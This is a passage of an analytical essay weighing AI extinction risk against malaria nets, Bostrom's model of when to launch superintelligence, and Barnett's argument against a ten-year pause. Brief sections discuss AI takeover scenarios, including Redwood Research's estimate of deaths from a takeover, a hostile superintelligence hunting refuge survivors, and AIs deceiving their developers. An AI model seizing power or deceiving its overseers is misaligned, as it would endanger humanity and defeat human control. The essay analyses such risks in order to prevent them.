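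Researchers can't do the same for extinction. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* calls randomised trials impossible and recommends estimating intermediate results instead. An intermediate result might be a new way of monitoring AI systems that catches more dangerous behaviour than the old one. Someone still has to guess how much the better monitoring lowers the chance that AI kills everyone. Open Philanthropy, a large funder, once admitted that it lacked a strong understanding of how more money for preventing global catastrophes would reduce the risk.

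Still, a donor only needs to judge whether the effect is above or below the break-even point. Suppose there is a 10% chance that $1 billion removes 1% of the risk, and a 90% chance that it removes only 0.001%. On average it removes about 0.1%. If the risk of catastrophe is 1%, this lowers it by 0.001 percentage points, and nets are better. If the risk is 10%, this lowers it by 0.01 percentage points, which is above the break-even point in every row of the earlier table.

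This is a reasonable way to decide under uncertainty, but almost all of the average comes from the 10% chance that the optimistic guess is right. A donor who lowered that chance to 1%, without new evidence, would cut the estimated value of AI safety by about nine-tenths. GiveWell's estimates also involve guesses, such as how other funders will react to its grant, but none of them is likely to change the result by a factor of ten.

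### Work that fails or makes things worse

Some safety research will achieve nothing, and we can account for that by averaging over successes and failures. Research that does harm is a more serious problem because it cancels out successes elsewhere. A method for making AI systems follow instructions could also make them more profitable and speed up the race to build stronger ones. Rethink Priorities notes that one bad intervention can damage related work, especially in policy, and thinks this concern may matter most for AI. Laing pointed out that people still disagree about whether those who worked on AI risk have done more good than harm so far.

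Suppose a $1 billion AI safety programme has a 40% chance of lowering the risk by 0.02 percentage points and a 30% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected reduction is 0.002 percentage points, which is too small for the programme to do more good than bed nets. If the chance of harm were 10%, the expected reduction would be 0.006 percentage points, and the programme would do more good than bed nets unless the catastrophe was decades away.

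Such a balance can be fragile, as Rethink Priorities' worked example shows. When the model gives almost no weight to the most optimistic 2.5% of outcomes, the AI fund's score changes from about +10^30 to −2.7 × 10^31, while GiveWell's barely changes. The AI fund's negative score is about 25 times the size of its original positive one, which implies that the original was a small difference between much larger gains and losses. The AI figures include the far future, but the same worry applies to living people, since anything that makes extinction more likely endangers them too.

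The best reply is that donors can choose projects that are less likely to backfire. Work that only tests whether a model is dangerous seems safer in this respect than lobbying for a law or improving a method that companies will use in their products. Funding nets can also do some harm. GiveWell worries that its grant could overburden Congo's malaria programme or lead other funders to give less, though neither effect could plausibly kill as many people as a mistake about AI.

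### What the next dollar buys

Past successes in AI safety don't show what another donation would achieve, because funders try to support the best projects first. Rethink Priorities therefore lowers a fund's score as the fund receives more money.

The same is true of global health. GiveWell expects to grant more than $1 billion in 2026, up from $418 million in 2025, partly because its largest supporter, Coefficient Giving, raised its contribution for the year from $175 million to $1 billion. GiveWell says it could still use more, but it will fund programmes that are as little as 6 times as cost-effective as its benchmark, compared with 16 times for the Congo nets. If an extra donation went to a programme that just met this standard, saving a life would cost the equivalent of about $11,000. The break-even cut for AI safety would then be only 0.0011 points, counting lives.

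It would be unfair to compare the average bed-net grant with the last dollar spent on AI safety, or the best AI project with the last dollar spent on health. AI safety donors have less help making a fair comparison. A contributor to *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* reports that Longview Philanthropy uses cost-effectiveness estimates when advising people who want to give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety. Someone giving $4,100 falls below that threshold and has to find a project where that sum lowers the chance of everyone dying by one in 8.2 billion.

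### A likely benefit or a long shot

Even when the two options save the same number of lives in expectation, their odds of success are very different. A billion dollars spent on nets will almost certainly save a large number of children, probably around 240,000. If the same amount spent on AI safety lowers the risk of extinction by 0.003 percentage points, it has about a one-in-33,000 chance of saving everyone, and otherwise prevents no deaths from extinction.

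A donor who especially wants to avoid achieving nothing, or who gives extra weight to causing harm, should choose nets. Rethink Priorities' *Data Viewer (user guide) for Donor Compass and Cross-Cause Fund* describes a setting that multiplies harms by five. With this setting, the programme with a 40% chance of success and a 10% chance of harm goes from an expected risk cut of 0.006 points to a loss equivalent to a 0.002-point increase in risk.

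But aversion to risk can also favour AI safety. Someone who most wants to avoid the worst possible outcomes has a strong reason to try to prevent everyone's death, even if the money will probably make no difference. Nanda compares this to bridges and planes, for which people would consider a 0.1% chance of failure far too high. A billion dollars spent on preventing a disaster isn't necessarily wasted if the disaster never comes.

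The comparison supports spending some money on unlikely disasters. It doesn't settle whether to do so while children are dying of malaria because they lack a net that costs about $6 to deliver, and a donor can reasonably care that those deaths are certain.

Thorstad also mentions *ambiguity aversion*, a dislike of gambles whose odds are unknown. This tends to favour nets because GiveWell has much better evidence for its probabilities. A donor who relied on the more pessimistic guesses about AI safety spending would conclude that saving a life that way costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. But leaving the danger alone is also a gamble with unknown odds. That is a good reason for society to spend something on AI safety, but a weaker reason for an individual donor to choose it over nets, because one donation hardly changes those odds.

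### Which assumptions decide the ranking

If saving a life through global health costs $4,100, $1 billion spent on AI safety has to remove 3% of a 0.1% risk, 0.3% of a 1% risk or 0.03% of a 10% risk to save as many lives. Counting years of life instead of lives raises each requirement by half. Changing the date of the catastrophe or leaving out unborn children alters the result by about a factor of two, but forecasts of the risk differ by a factor of several hundred, and guesses about what $1 billion achieves differ by a factor of a thousand.

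The ranking therefore depends mainly on the probability of catastrophe and the fraction of that probability that the next donation would remove. The donor's attitude to risk matters most when these two numbers make AI safety about as cost-effective as bed nets, or when the donor thinks AI safety work has a serious chance of backfiring.

If the risk is 1%, Nanda's minimum, AI safety is competitive with nets but not clearly better, because removing 0.3% of the risk for $1 billion is plausible but only a guess. The case for AI safety is much stronger at Nanda's own estimate of 10–20%, since the same money could remove a tenth of that share or less and still save more living people than nets.

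## How much extinction risk living people should accept for longer lives

The comparison between AI safety and malaria nets covers only the deaths AI might cause, but superintelligence might also cure ageing. If it could, even a large risk of extinction might be worth taking for someone who counts only living people. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom calculates how large a risk. He thinks building superintelligence is more like dangerous surgery for severe heart disease than like Russian roulette, because a patient who refuses the surgery will die of the disease.

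### The break-even risk

If a person has the same chance *m* of dying every year, their life expectancy is 1/*m* years, so a yearly risk of 1/40 gives 40 years. Multiplying by a weight *q* for the quality of each year gives their quality-adjusted life expectancy, *q*/*m*. Let 0 stand for life before superintelligence and 1 for life after a successful launch. Suppose launching now has a probability *p* of killing everyone at once.

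- Never launching gives *q*₀/*m*₀.
- Launching now gives (1 − *p*) × *q*₁/*m*₁.

Launching gives more if

*p* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁)/(*q*₁ × *m*₀).

Bostrom puts the average remaining life expectancy of people alive today at 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. The second figure assumes that new medicine would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%. The break-even risk is the highest chance of extinction people could accept without being worse off on average. If superintelligence lengthens life but doesn't improve its quality, that risk is 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If superintelligence adds only 20 years, the break-even risk is 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If it also makes all 60 years twice as good, the break-even risk rises to 1 − 40/120, or 67%.

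The 97% is a break-even point, not a recommendation. At that risk, people have 34 chances in 35 of dying immediately and one in 35 of living for 1,400 years, an average of 40 years, which is what they already expect. When a critic treated 97% as an acceptable risk under the model, Bostrom replied that this was highly misleading because the model leaves out many things that matter. His later models add some of them.

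The rule also assumes that everyone gets the medicine. If only a tenth of people got it and the rest lived as long as now, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, and the break-even risk would fall to 77%. The other nine-tenths would gain no extra years, so any risk would lower their life expectancy.

A failed launch could also lead to something worse than death. A commenter on Bostrom's paper worried that the people who controlled a superintelligence could keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If half of all failed launches led to 1,400 years of life as bad as ordinary life is good, the break-even probability of failure would be 65%.

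### Waiting for safer AI

In practice the choice isn't only between launching now and never launching. Waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer, but people die in the meantime. Bostrom assumes that safety work lowers the risk by a fixed proportion each year. If *r* is the continuous rate of decline (about 0.105 for a fall of 10% a year) and *p*₀ is the risk today, the best time to launch is

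*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

This is the same as waiting until the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*), whatever the starting risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year, that level is about 19%. Another year of research would then lower the risk by almost 2 percentage points, but 2.5% of people would die during the year. About four-fifths of them would have survived a launch, so the gain and the loss cancel out.

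The table gives Bostrom's best waiting times, with one misprint corrected, and the risk at which launching becomes best.

| Fall in risk per year | Launch once risk is below | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | 69% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years | 31 years |
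| 10% | 19% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and falls slowly but steadily. If it falls quickly, a short wait is enough. If it hardly falls at all, people die while waiting for very little extra safety.

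But the model greatly overstates how many people die during a short wait. At a yearly death rate of 2.5%, about 200 million people would die in the first year, more than three times the real figure of 62 million (0.76% of the population). An average of 40 remaining years is about right, but most people alive today will die decades from now, and a constant death rate makes many of those deaths come too early.

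With a yearly death rate of 0.76% instead of 2.5%, and risk falling by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when risk reaches about 6% instead of 19%. If risk is 20% today, the best wait is about eleven years instead of eight months, or slightly less because death rates rise with age. Bostrom's later models also assume a 2.5% death rate, so their waits are too short as well.

### Discounting, better lives and aversion to risk

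Counting all 1,400 years equally also favours launching early. Many people care less about a year in the distant future than about next year. If each year counts 3% less than the one before, 1,400 years of expected life are worth about 33 years today, and the 40 years people already expect are worth 18. The break-even risk then falls from 97% to 44%.

The next table adds Bostrom's assumptions one at a time. The waiting times are his and assume that the risk falls by 10% a year. The break-even risks follow from the same assumptions, except that safety never improves.

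| Assumptions | Break-even risk | Best wait, 20% risk today | Best wait, 50% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Each year counts 3% less than the last | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life also becomes twice as good | 72% | Launch now | 6.7 years |
| Extra years also have diminishing value | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

A better life after launch is a reason to launch sooner, but only up to a point. If the risk started at 50%, the best wait would fall from 6.7 years to 4.1 if life became ten times as good instead of twice as good. However good life became, it would still be best to wait while the risk was above about 34%, because people have to survive the launch to enjoy it.

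Better lives can also reverse the effect of discounting on the wait. Suppose the risk starts at 50%. If life gets longer but no better, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years. If life also becomes twice as good, the same change shortens the wait from 7.7 to 5.7 years, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

Diminishing value means ten more years matter less to someone who would otherwise live 1,390 years than to someone who would otherwise live 30. Bostrom notes that few people would toss a coin to decide whether they die now or live twice as long. He models this by raising the number of discounted, quality-adjusted years to the power 0.74, a typical value in health economics. He concludes that even substantial aversion to risk doesn't radically change the results.

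That conclusion depends on what counts as substantial. With a power of 0.74, doubling your good years makes your life 1.67 times as valuable. You would refuse the coin toss but accept a 39% chance of immediate death to double those years. Most people are probably far more cautious. If they would accept at most a 10% chance of death, the break-even risk in the last row of the table would be about 18% instead of 61%. If they would accept at most a 1% chance, it would be less than 2%. So people who count only their own lives can still reject most of the gambles in the paper.

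### A pause once AGI exists

Safety research may go much faster once researchers have a finished system to study. Bostrom therefore divides the wait into the time before artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists and a deliberate pause between building it and using it widely. During the pause, they could test the system and use it to help with their work.

In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about three and a half months and 25% a year for the next twelve. Progress then slows to 5% a year for five years and 2% a year after that. With the discounting, better lives and diminishing value of the previous table, the best pause depends on how risky a launch would be today:

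| Risk if launched today | 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best pause after AGI arrives | None | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years | 5.0 years |

Pauses of 3.6 months and 1.3 years recur across his eight scenarios because he assumes progress slows at those points, so they aren't evidence about how long a real pause should be. A pause of 1.3 years roughly halves the risk, while the following five years lower it by only another quarter. If the risk is 50% today, the best policy in this scenario still means launching AI with a 20% chance of killing everyone.

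If developers can also speed up the arrival of AGI, and the risk today is 20%, it is best to have AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. Launch would come 3.7 years earlier than without intervention. Bostrom summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice to hurry assumes that one year with the finished system is worth several years of earlier research, and that developers will actually pause once they have AGI.

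He also considers what happens if nobody knows how risky the system is. In this version, developers test it each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and riskier systems fail more often. In the five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another scenario, it shortens the wait by about two years, because systems that keep passing can launch sooner. These results depend on developers being willing to act on a failed test.

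Bostrom also worries that a real pause might come too early, drive research into secret military projects or turn into a permanent ban. He prefers that a leading developer use its head start to take extra precautions, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he acknowledges that leads were only a few months long when he wrote.

### The old, the sick and the young

The best launch date also depends on age. At American death rates, and with a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, someone who wants to live as long as possible should want superintelligence launched now if they are 80, in nine or ten years if they are 50, and in about two decades if they are 20. A 20-year-old's risk of death is already as low as Bostrom expects superintelligence to make it, so waiting adds almost nothing to that risk at first.

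Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to want an early launch than people who are healthy and comfortable. Averaging over everyone hides this conflict, and so does giving everyone a yearly death rate of 2.5%. Bostrom argues that if society gives priority to the worse off, the best date should be earlier still, but he doesn't calculate by how much.

The argument depends on who counts as worse off. An 80-year-old has few years left, but a 20-year-old who dies in a failed launch has had far less life. Some people think about 70 years makes a full life and later years add little. On that view, the young have the stronger claim, and the best launch date would be significantly later.

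Bostrom rejects this view. He suspects that people see little value in very long lives because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which the new medicine would cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but it doesn't show that their wish for more time should outweigh a young person's interest in reaching 70.

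People may also care how the launch date affects their family. A grandmother might prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they might prefer an earlier one for hers. Bostrom thinks these concerns roughly cancel out, but that seems hasty because many old people would refuse to gamble with a grandchild's life to extend their own, and few would want the grandchild to take the gamble for them.

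### Longer lives without superintelligence

Ordinary medicine might also slow ageing. One commenter on Bostrom's paper complained that it models safety research in great detail but never estimates the chance of a medical breakthrough without superintelligence. This matters because the whole case for hurrying depends on the deaths that only superintelligence could prevent.

If there is a 20% chance that ordinary research will give people now alive the same 1,400 years, their life expectancy without superintelligence is 312 years, and the break-even risk falls from 97% to 78%. That risk is still very high, but the prospect of longer lives without superintelligence can have a larger effect on the best launch date. Bostrom considers a case in which the death rate falls to one in 1,400 a year as soon as AGI exists, before anyone launches it. In the scenario where AGI is five years away and the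 risk is 50% today, this lengthens the best pause from 1.3 to 6.3 years.

Bostrom agrees that better longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer for safer AI, even if the medicine hadn't arrived yet. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, most of them could expect to be alive in fifty years, and waiting that long might make sense. But he notes that progress has been slow so far, and expects new treatments to need long trials and then more time to reach most of the world.

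Another commenter suggested cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. If it works, someone who dies during a pause could still live a very long life. Bostrom thinks there is some chance that existing methods preserve people well enough, but hardly anyone uses them. Cryonics and ordinary medicine both weaken the claim that everyone dies if nobody builds superintelligence, but neither justifies treating deaths during a delay as harmless.

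### A chance that everyone dies and the certain death of some

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk in his model can also mean the expected share of people killed. One critic pointed out that, in the simplest model, a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone is therefore as good as one that is certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% lives of 1,400 years. Yet almost everyone would be horrified by a plan to kill 97% of humanity so that the rest could live longer.

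The critic added that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think gambling with everyone's lives is worse, because the other plan leaves survivors who can have children. The problem also arises at risks below 97%. If the risk is 50% today and falls by 5% a year, the undiscounted model's best policy is to launch when the risk reaches 32%, and killing 32% of people for the benefit of the others would also be monstrous.

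Bostrom answered that deliberately killing people at random may be morally different from letting technology develop, even if the consequences are the same. He also pointed out that killing a random 97% of people would give everyone an equal chance but result in very unequal lives, which some egalitarians would object to.

Both replies identify real differences. But a launch is also something people do, and whoever ordered one at a known risk of 32% could hardly describe it as letting technology develop. The unequal outcomes don't settle the matter either, since killing the survivors too would be an odd way to make the plan fairer. The objection shows that a gain in average life expectancy isn't enough to justify a launch. It doesn't show that every risk is unacceptable, because people routinely accept small risks to others, such as by driving.

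### Continuation and consent

The researcher Jan Kulveit objected that living people want more than long and pleasant lives. They also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that AI could help people understand the world better. He accepted that people have such preferences, but said the wish for humanity to continue belonged in a separate analysis of how to minimise existential risk, which he had set aside.

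How much this omission matters depends on how strong the wish is. Suppose someone values humanity's survival as much as the 40 years each living person has left. Adding 40 years to both sides of the simplest model lowers the break-even risk only from 97% to 94%. If they value it as much as a 1,400-year life for everyone alive, the break-even risk falls to 49%.

A modest concern for future generations has more effect on the best launch date. A commenter on Bostrom's paper supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. If the risk started at 20% and fell by 10% a year, they would wait 11 years to launch instead of eight months. Their life expectancy would fall from 1,120 to 1,008 years, and the risk of extinction at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%.

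Another commenter, habryka, thought that a person-affecting view decides the answer in advance. If only AI can give this generation very long lives, and only this generation matters, it should gamble almost everything on AI. Earlier generations with the same outlook would have gambled too, and we might not be here. This exaggerates slightly, because in the simplest model a generation with 40 years left needs at least a one-in-35 chance of success for the gamble to be worthwhile. But if ten generations in a row each took a 50% risk of extinction, humanity would have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of surviving them all.

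Bostrom said he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible ethics, so it is worth finding out what it implies. He also said that his earlier papers, which gave full weight to future generations, were even further from how governments make decisions.

Haggstrom finds this kind of defence too convenient. When critics object to the apparent advice to rush ahead, Bostrom can say he was only exploring what follows from one moral view. Haggstrom thinks he should take responsibility for publishing this analysis first and leaving the other analysis for a future that may never come. The complaint is partly fair. Bostrom says in the paper that it doesn't support any particular policy by itself, but he also states without qualification that surgery is the appropriate analogy.

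Haggstrom doubts that the model describes what people want even for themselves. He expects that if you asked an average person what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000, they would reject the whole idea rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. He calls it paternalism to reply that they are confused about their own interests.

Haggstrom's strongest objection is that the paper never mentions consent. He doesn't require every person on Earth to agree, since that would amount to a ban, but he thinks a solid majority should agree. When Kulveit raised a similar worry, Bostrom answered that a patient makes the final decision about surgery and can still benefit from an analysis of the risks. That is a reason to do the calculation, but a surgeon may not operate on someone who refuses, however many years the operation would add, and nobody could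 opt out of a launch that might kill everyone.

### Future generations and earlier models

In "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom counted future people and thought that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point was worth a delay of more than ten million years. In the simplest 2026 timing model, with a risk of 20%, the same reduction is worth a delay of about six months, or about two years if the model uses the real death rate.

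The break-even risk changes just as much. Bostrom's 10^16 future lives amount to about 120 million years of life for every person alive today. Counting those lives, the break-even risk would be about one in 90,000 if launching superintelligence lengthened only the lives of people now alive. Bostrom planned to analyse the best launch date from this impersonal perspective too, but said that he might never do so.

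A longtermist could accept a larger risk if superintelligence would also protect humanity from other dangers. Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) weighs the danger of deploying AI against threats such as engineered viruses and nuclear war, which continue while people wait. Suppose those threats carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, superintelligence would remove them, and safety work cuts the AI risk by a tenth each year. In a model of this kind, the best time to launch is when the AI risk has fallen to about 1%. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more risk, so giving them better safety techniques might not always reduce existential risk.

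In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Jones asks a related question: how long should a society use AI that makes it richer but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction? According to Bostrom's summary, the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Someone who is already comfortable gains little from ten times the income and would lose a great deal by dying. But Jones finds that people should tolerate a much larger total extinction risk if AI lowers their chance of dying from other causes, because a longer life gives them more time to enjoy what they already have.

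## Whether the two measures recommend the same AI safety priorities

The choice of when to launch superintelligence involves a tradeoff between the interests of living people and those of future generations, but most AI safety work doesn't. For example, a reliable way to stop AI systems from deceiving their developers would make people alive today safer and make humanity more likely to have a long future. The two measures lead to different priorities when an option would shorten the lives of people alive today, or could save humanity without saving many of them.

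| Option | Present-lives measure | Lost-future measure |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Worth funding if it removes enough risk per dollar | Worth funding even if it removes very little |
| Testing before release | Worthwhile for any danger that could kill many people | Worthwhile mainly for dangers that could end humanity |
| Pause of a few months | Good if it lowers the risk by at least 0.07 points per month | Good if it lowers the total risk of extinction |
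| Pause of ten years | Good if it lowers the risk by at least 8 points | Good if it lowers the total risk of extinction |
| Permanent ban | Bad if AI would greatly lengthen lives, unless the risk is very high | Bad if humanity needs AI to settle other stars, unless AI can never be safe |
| Refuges | Almost worthless | Very valuable if the survivors could rebuild |
| Preventing permanent loss of control without deaths | Important only if living people would suffer | Possibly as important as preventing extinction |

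The figures for pauses assume that AI would otherwise prevent every death.

### Why the measures usually agree

Suppose two projects cost the same, and one lowers this decade's risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points while the other lowers it by 0.02. The second project saves twice as many living people in expectation (1.64 million instead of 820,000) and twice as many future lives (two trillion instead of one trillion, if 10^16 are at stake). Each measure multiplies the same reduction in risk by a fixed number, so both rank the projects the same way. This is true of any set of projects that cost only money and affect only the chance that everyone dies soon. People using the two measures can still disagree about how much to spend, or whether to buy malaria nets instead.

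Alignment research is the clearest example of a priority under both measures. Shulman and Thornley recommend that the US government fund work to make even very powerful AI systems do what their developers intend. They also recommend funding interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside neural networks, and research on the rules and institutions that should govern AI. Longtermists would fund much the same work.

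This is why Shulman and Thornley expect a government guided by ordinary cost-benefit analysis to reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist one. They support this with an invented example rather than data, but it is plausible for a field that has had so little money. Their claim would be wrong if superintelligence could be made safe only by delaying it for decades, because the delay could be far worse for living people than paying for any research budget.

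Testing is also attractive on both measures. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law under which government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models. Companies would also have to assess the risks of a new model before training it or using it internally, and give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, supports all three requirements in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) but is otherwise quite critical of Amodei's plans.

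The two measures may lead to different choices about what to test for. Shulman and Thornley describe a similar difference over nuclear weapons. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 5%, but the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe at 0.1%. Preventing nuclear war is therefore a good way to save living people but a less effective way to protect the distant future. A longtermist government would probably move some of the money it spends on preventing nuclear war to reducing risks from AI and pandemics.

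Suppose an AI model could help a terrorist make a virus that would kill a billion people. That would be about an eighth as bad as extinction on the present-lives measure, but only a ten-millionth as bad on the lost-future measure, provided civilisation recovers. A longtermist might therefore spend less on testing whether models can help make such weapons and more on testing for signs that a model would try to seize power. But nobody designing a virus can be sure how many people it will kill, so a test that catches dangerous help with biology protects against both a billion deaths and extinction.

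### Refuges

A refuge is a large, well-equipped shelter whose occupants could survive a catastrophe and then rebuild civilisation. Shulman and Thornley call it a "pure longtermist good" because it does little for the present generation. They think a strongly longtermist government might even build self-sustaining colonies, underground or in remote places, whose residents would stay permanently isolated in case the rest of humanity died.

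A rough calculation shows how much the measures differ. Suppose $1 billion pays for refuges for 10,000 people, and there is a one-in-1,000 chance that a virus kills everyone outside while the refuges are in use. The refuges save ten people in expectation, at $100 million each, about 24,000 times the cost per life saved of GiveWell's latest grant for nets. But if the survivors had an even chance of rebuilding, the refuges would also save five trillion future lives in expectation.

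A person can favor refuges without accepting such enormous numbers. Someone who values humanity's survival as much as the lives of everyone now alive would count that 50% chance of rebuilding as worth 4.1 billion lives. Because the virus has a one-in-1,000 chance of occurring, the refuges' expected value is 4.1 million lives, at about $240 each. The inputs are guesses, but even if the refuges were a tenth as effective, this person would still get more value per dollar from them than from nets.

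Refuges are much less useful against a hostile superintelligence than against a virus, because a superintelligence could look for the survivors. The best case for refuges as AI safety work is therefore that people might use AI to make a biological weapon. Some preparations for such an attack would also protect people alive now. For example, an island country that could close its borders quickly and feed itself would be a refuge for its whole population, so its citizens would have selfish reasons to pay for the preparations.

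### Takeovers that leave survivors

An AI takeover might not kill everyone. Redwood Research's notes estimate that a takeover would kill about half of all people on average. Suppose the chance of a takeover is 10%. One research programme could halve that chance. Another could leave the chance at 10% but make AIs care enough about humans that a takeover would kill a quarter of people instead of half.

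Each programme would save about 205 million people alive today in expectation, so the present-lives measure would rank them equally if only deaths counted. A longtermist would usually prefer to halve the chance of a takeover, because the survivors of one may never regain control, and a permanently powerless humanity could have lost most of its potential. But if the AIs would rule well for a billion years, making them kinder might be just as good as making a takeover less likely. The choice then depends on how much it matters that humans run the world, which can't be settled by counting lives.

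If a human dictator used AI to rule forever and halved the value of everyone's remaining life, the dictatorship would be half as bad as extinction on the present-lives measure. Rules that keep any one person from controlling the most powerful systems therefore make sense on both measures, although a longtermist would give up much more to have them, since the regime could also rule over every later generation.

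### Barnett's case against a ten-year pause

Pausing AI development is different from most safety work because it costs living people time. *Superintelligence 27*, a summary of part of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, notes that a person-affecting perspective favours speed. Barnett put numbers on this in an exchange with Nanda:

1. Suppose AI has a 2% chance of killing everyone, and a ten-year pause would halve that chance. With 8.2 billion people alive, the pause saves about 80 million lives in expectation.
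2. About 63 million people die each year, and the number will rise to about 74 million by 2035. At an average of 68 million a year, 680 million people die during the pause.
3. If AI would have prevented all those deaths, the pause costs more than eight times as many lives as it saves.

For the average person, the pause trades a 1% chance of dying because of AI for an 8.3% chance of dying of something else. Barnett acknowledges that the two risks aren't quite alike. AI would threaten everyone equally, while most of the other deaths would be among the old. Death from AI might be quicker and less painful than death from disease, but people may prefer to die of old age because it is natural and humanity would continue after them.

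A year's delay could lead to up to 68 million deaths, or 0.83% of the 8.2 billion people alive, so it must lower the risk by about 0.8 percentage points to be worthwhile. Barnett's pause lowers it by only 0.1 points a year. Even if two years were enough to halve the 2% risk, the pause would lead to 136 million deaths and prevent 80 million. A pause that halved the risk within 14 months would prevent more deaths than it caused.

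On the lost-future measure, 68 million deaths are almost nothing compared with 10^16 lives. If AI were the only threat to humanity, a year's delay would be worthwhile even if it lowered the risk from AI by only a millionth of a percentage point. But other threats continue during a pause. If they carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, and superintelligence would remove that risk, each year's delay would have to lower the risk from AI by at least 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile. Barnett's pause would then only just break even on this measure too.

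With these numbers, the two measures disagree only about pauses that lower the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 0.8 percentage points a year, but that disagreement can add many years of waiting. If safety research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, Bostrom's timing model with the real death rate recommends launching when the risk is about 6%, while a longtermist would wait until it was about 1%. That would take another 17 years, during which more than a billion people would die.

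Barnett's rule accepts a 1% risk of extinction to avoid each year of delay. Taking that risk every year for a century would give a 63% chance of extinction, but superintelligence needs launching only once, so people following the rule would take the gamble only once. They would wait as long as each further year reduced the risk enough, then launch. The remaining risk at launch could still be several percent, which a longtermist would think far too high.

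### How many deaths AI would prevent

Barnett's figure of 680 million is the most lives that could be lost to a ten-year pause, because it assumes that AI would prevent every death. The next table varies that assumption, and its third row counts years of life instead of lives. If AI would give everyone another ten years, someone who dies during the pause loses those ten years, while someone killed by AI loses 50 (the 40 the average person has left plus the extra ten).

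| What AI would do | Cut in risk needed per year of delay |
|---|---|
| Prevent every death | 0.83 points |
| Prevent half of all deaths | 0.41 points |
| Postpone every death by ten years | 0.17 points |
| Prevent a tenth of all deaths | 0.08 points |

Barnett's pause saves living people on balance if AI would prevent fewer than about 12% of deaths. Some people who know the technology expect it to prevent far more. For example, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years.

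A long wait for cures after superintelligence arrives doesn't necessarily reduce the number of lives lost to a pause. If the cures would come ten years after superintelligence whenever it was built, delaying superintelligence by a year would delay the cures by a year, and another year's worth of people would die waiting.

A pause would do less harm if medical progress continued during it. Doctors and biologists could keep using existing AI systems, and a pause could restrict the largest training runs without restricting tools built for medicine. Nanda suggested to Barnett that there are probably better policies than a complete pause, which would achieve many of its benefits while allowing much better medical research. If existing AI could develop half of the cures on the same schedule, the harm from pausing would fall by half.

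### Higher estimates of the risk

Nanda agreed with Barnett that a pause is a bad idea if it lowers the risk by less than about one percentage point a year and future lives are given no weight. But he had used 1% only as a minimum he thought he could easily defend, and he expected a year's pause to reduce the risk by notably more. He admitted that this estimate was more controversial, and he also thought a true pause was nearly impossible.

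The size of the risk limits how long a worthwhile pause can last. Barnett put his own chance of being killed by AI within 20 years at roughly 4%. If everyone faced that risk and a pause removed all of it, a pause longer than about five years would cause more deaths than it prevented. At a risk of 25%, a ten-year pause would need to remove only a little more than a quarter of the risk to be worthwhile.

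A high risk also lowers the break-even point, because some of the people who die during the pause would have died in the catastrophe anyway. If the risk is 50%, a ten-year pause has to lower it by only 4.5 points, not 8.3. People who think AI is very dangerous therefore have two reasons to favour a pause, even if they count only people alive today.

Nanda also thought that slowing AI down seemed strongly in his own interest, because he was in his mid-twenties and thought he was unlikely to die of natural causes in the next 20 years. Barnett replied that an American man of 25 has about a 4.3% chance of dying before 45, roughly the same as his own estimate of the chance that AI would kill him. He added that if AI goes well it will probably make life much better, and asked whether Nanda had no elderly relatives he cared about.

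### Other harms from moving fast

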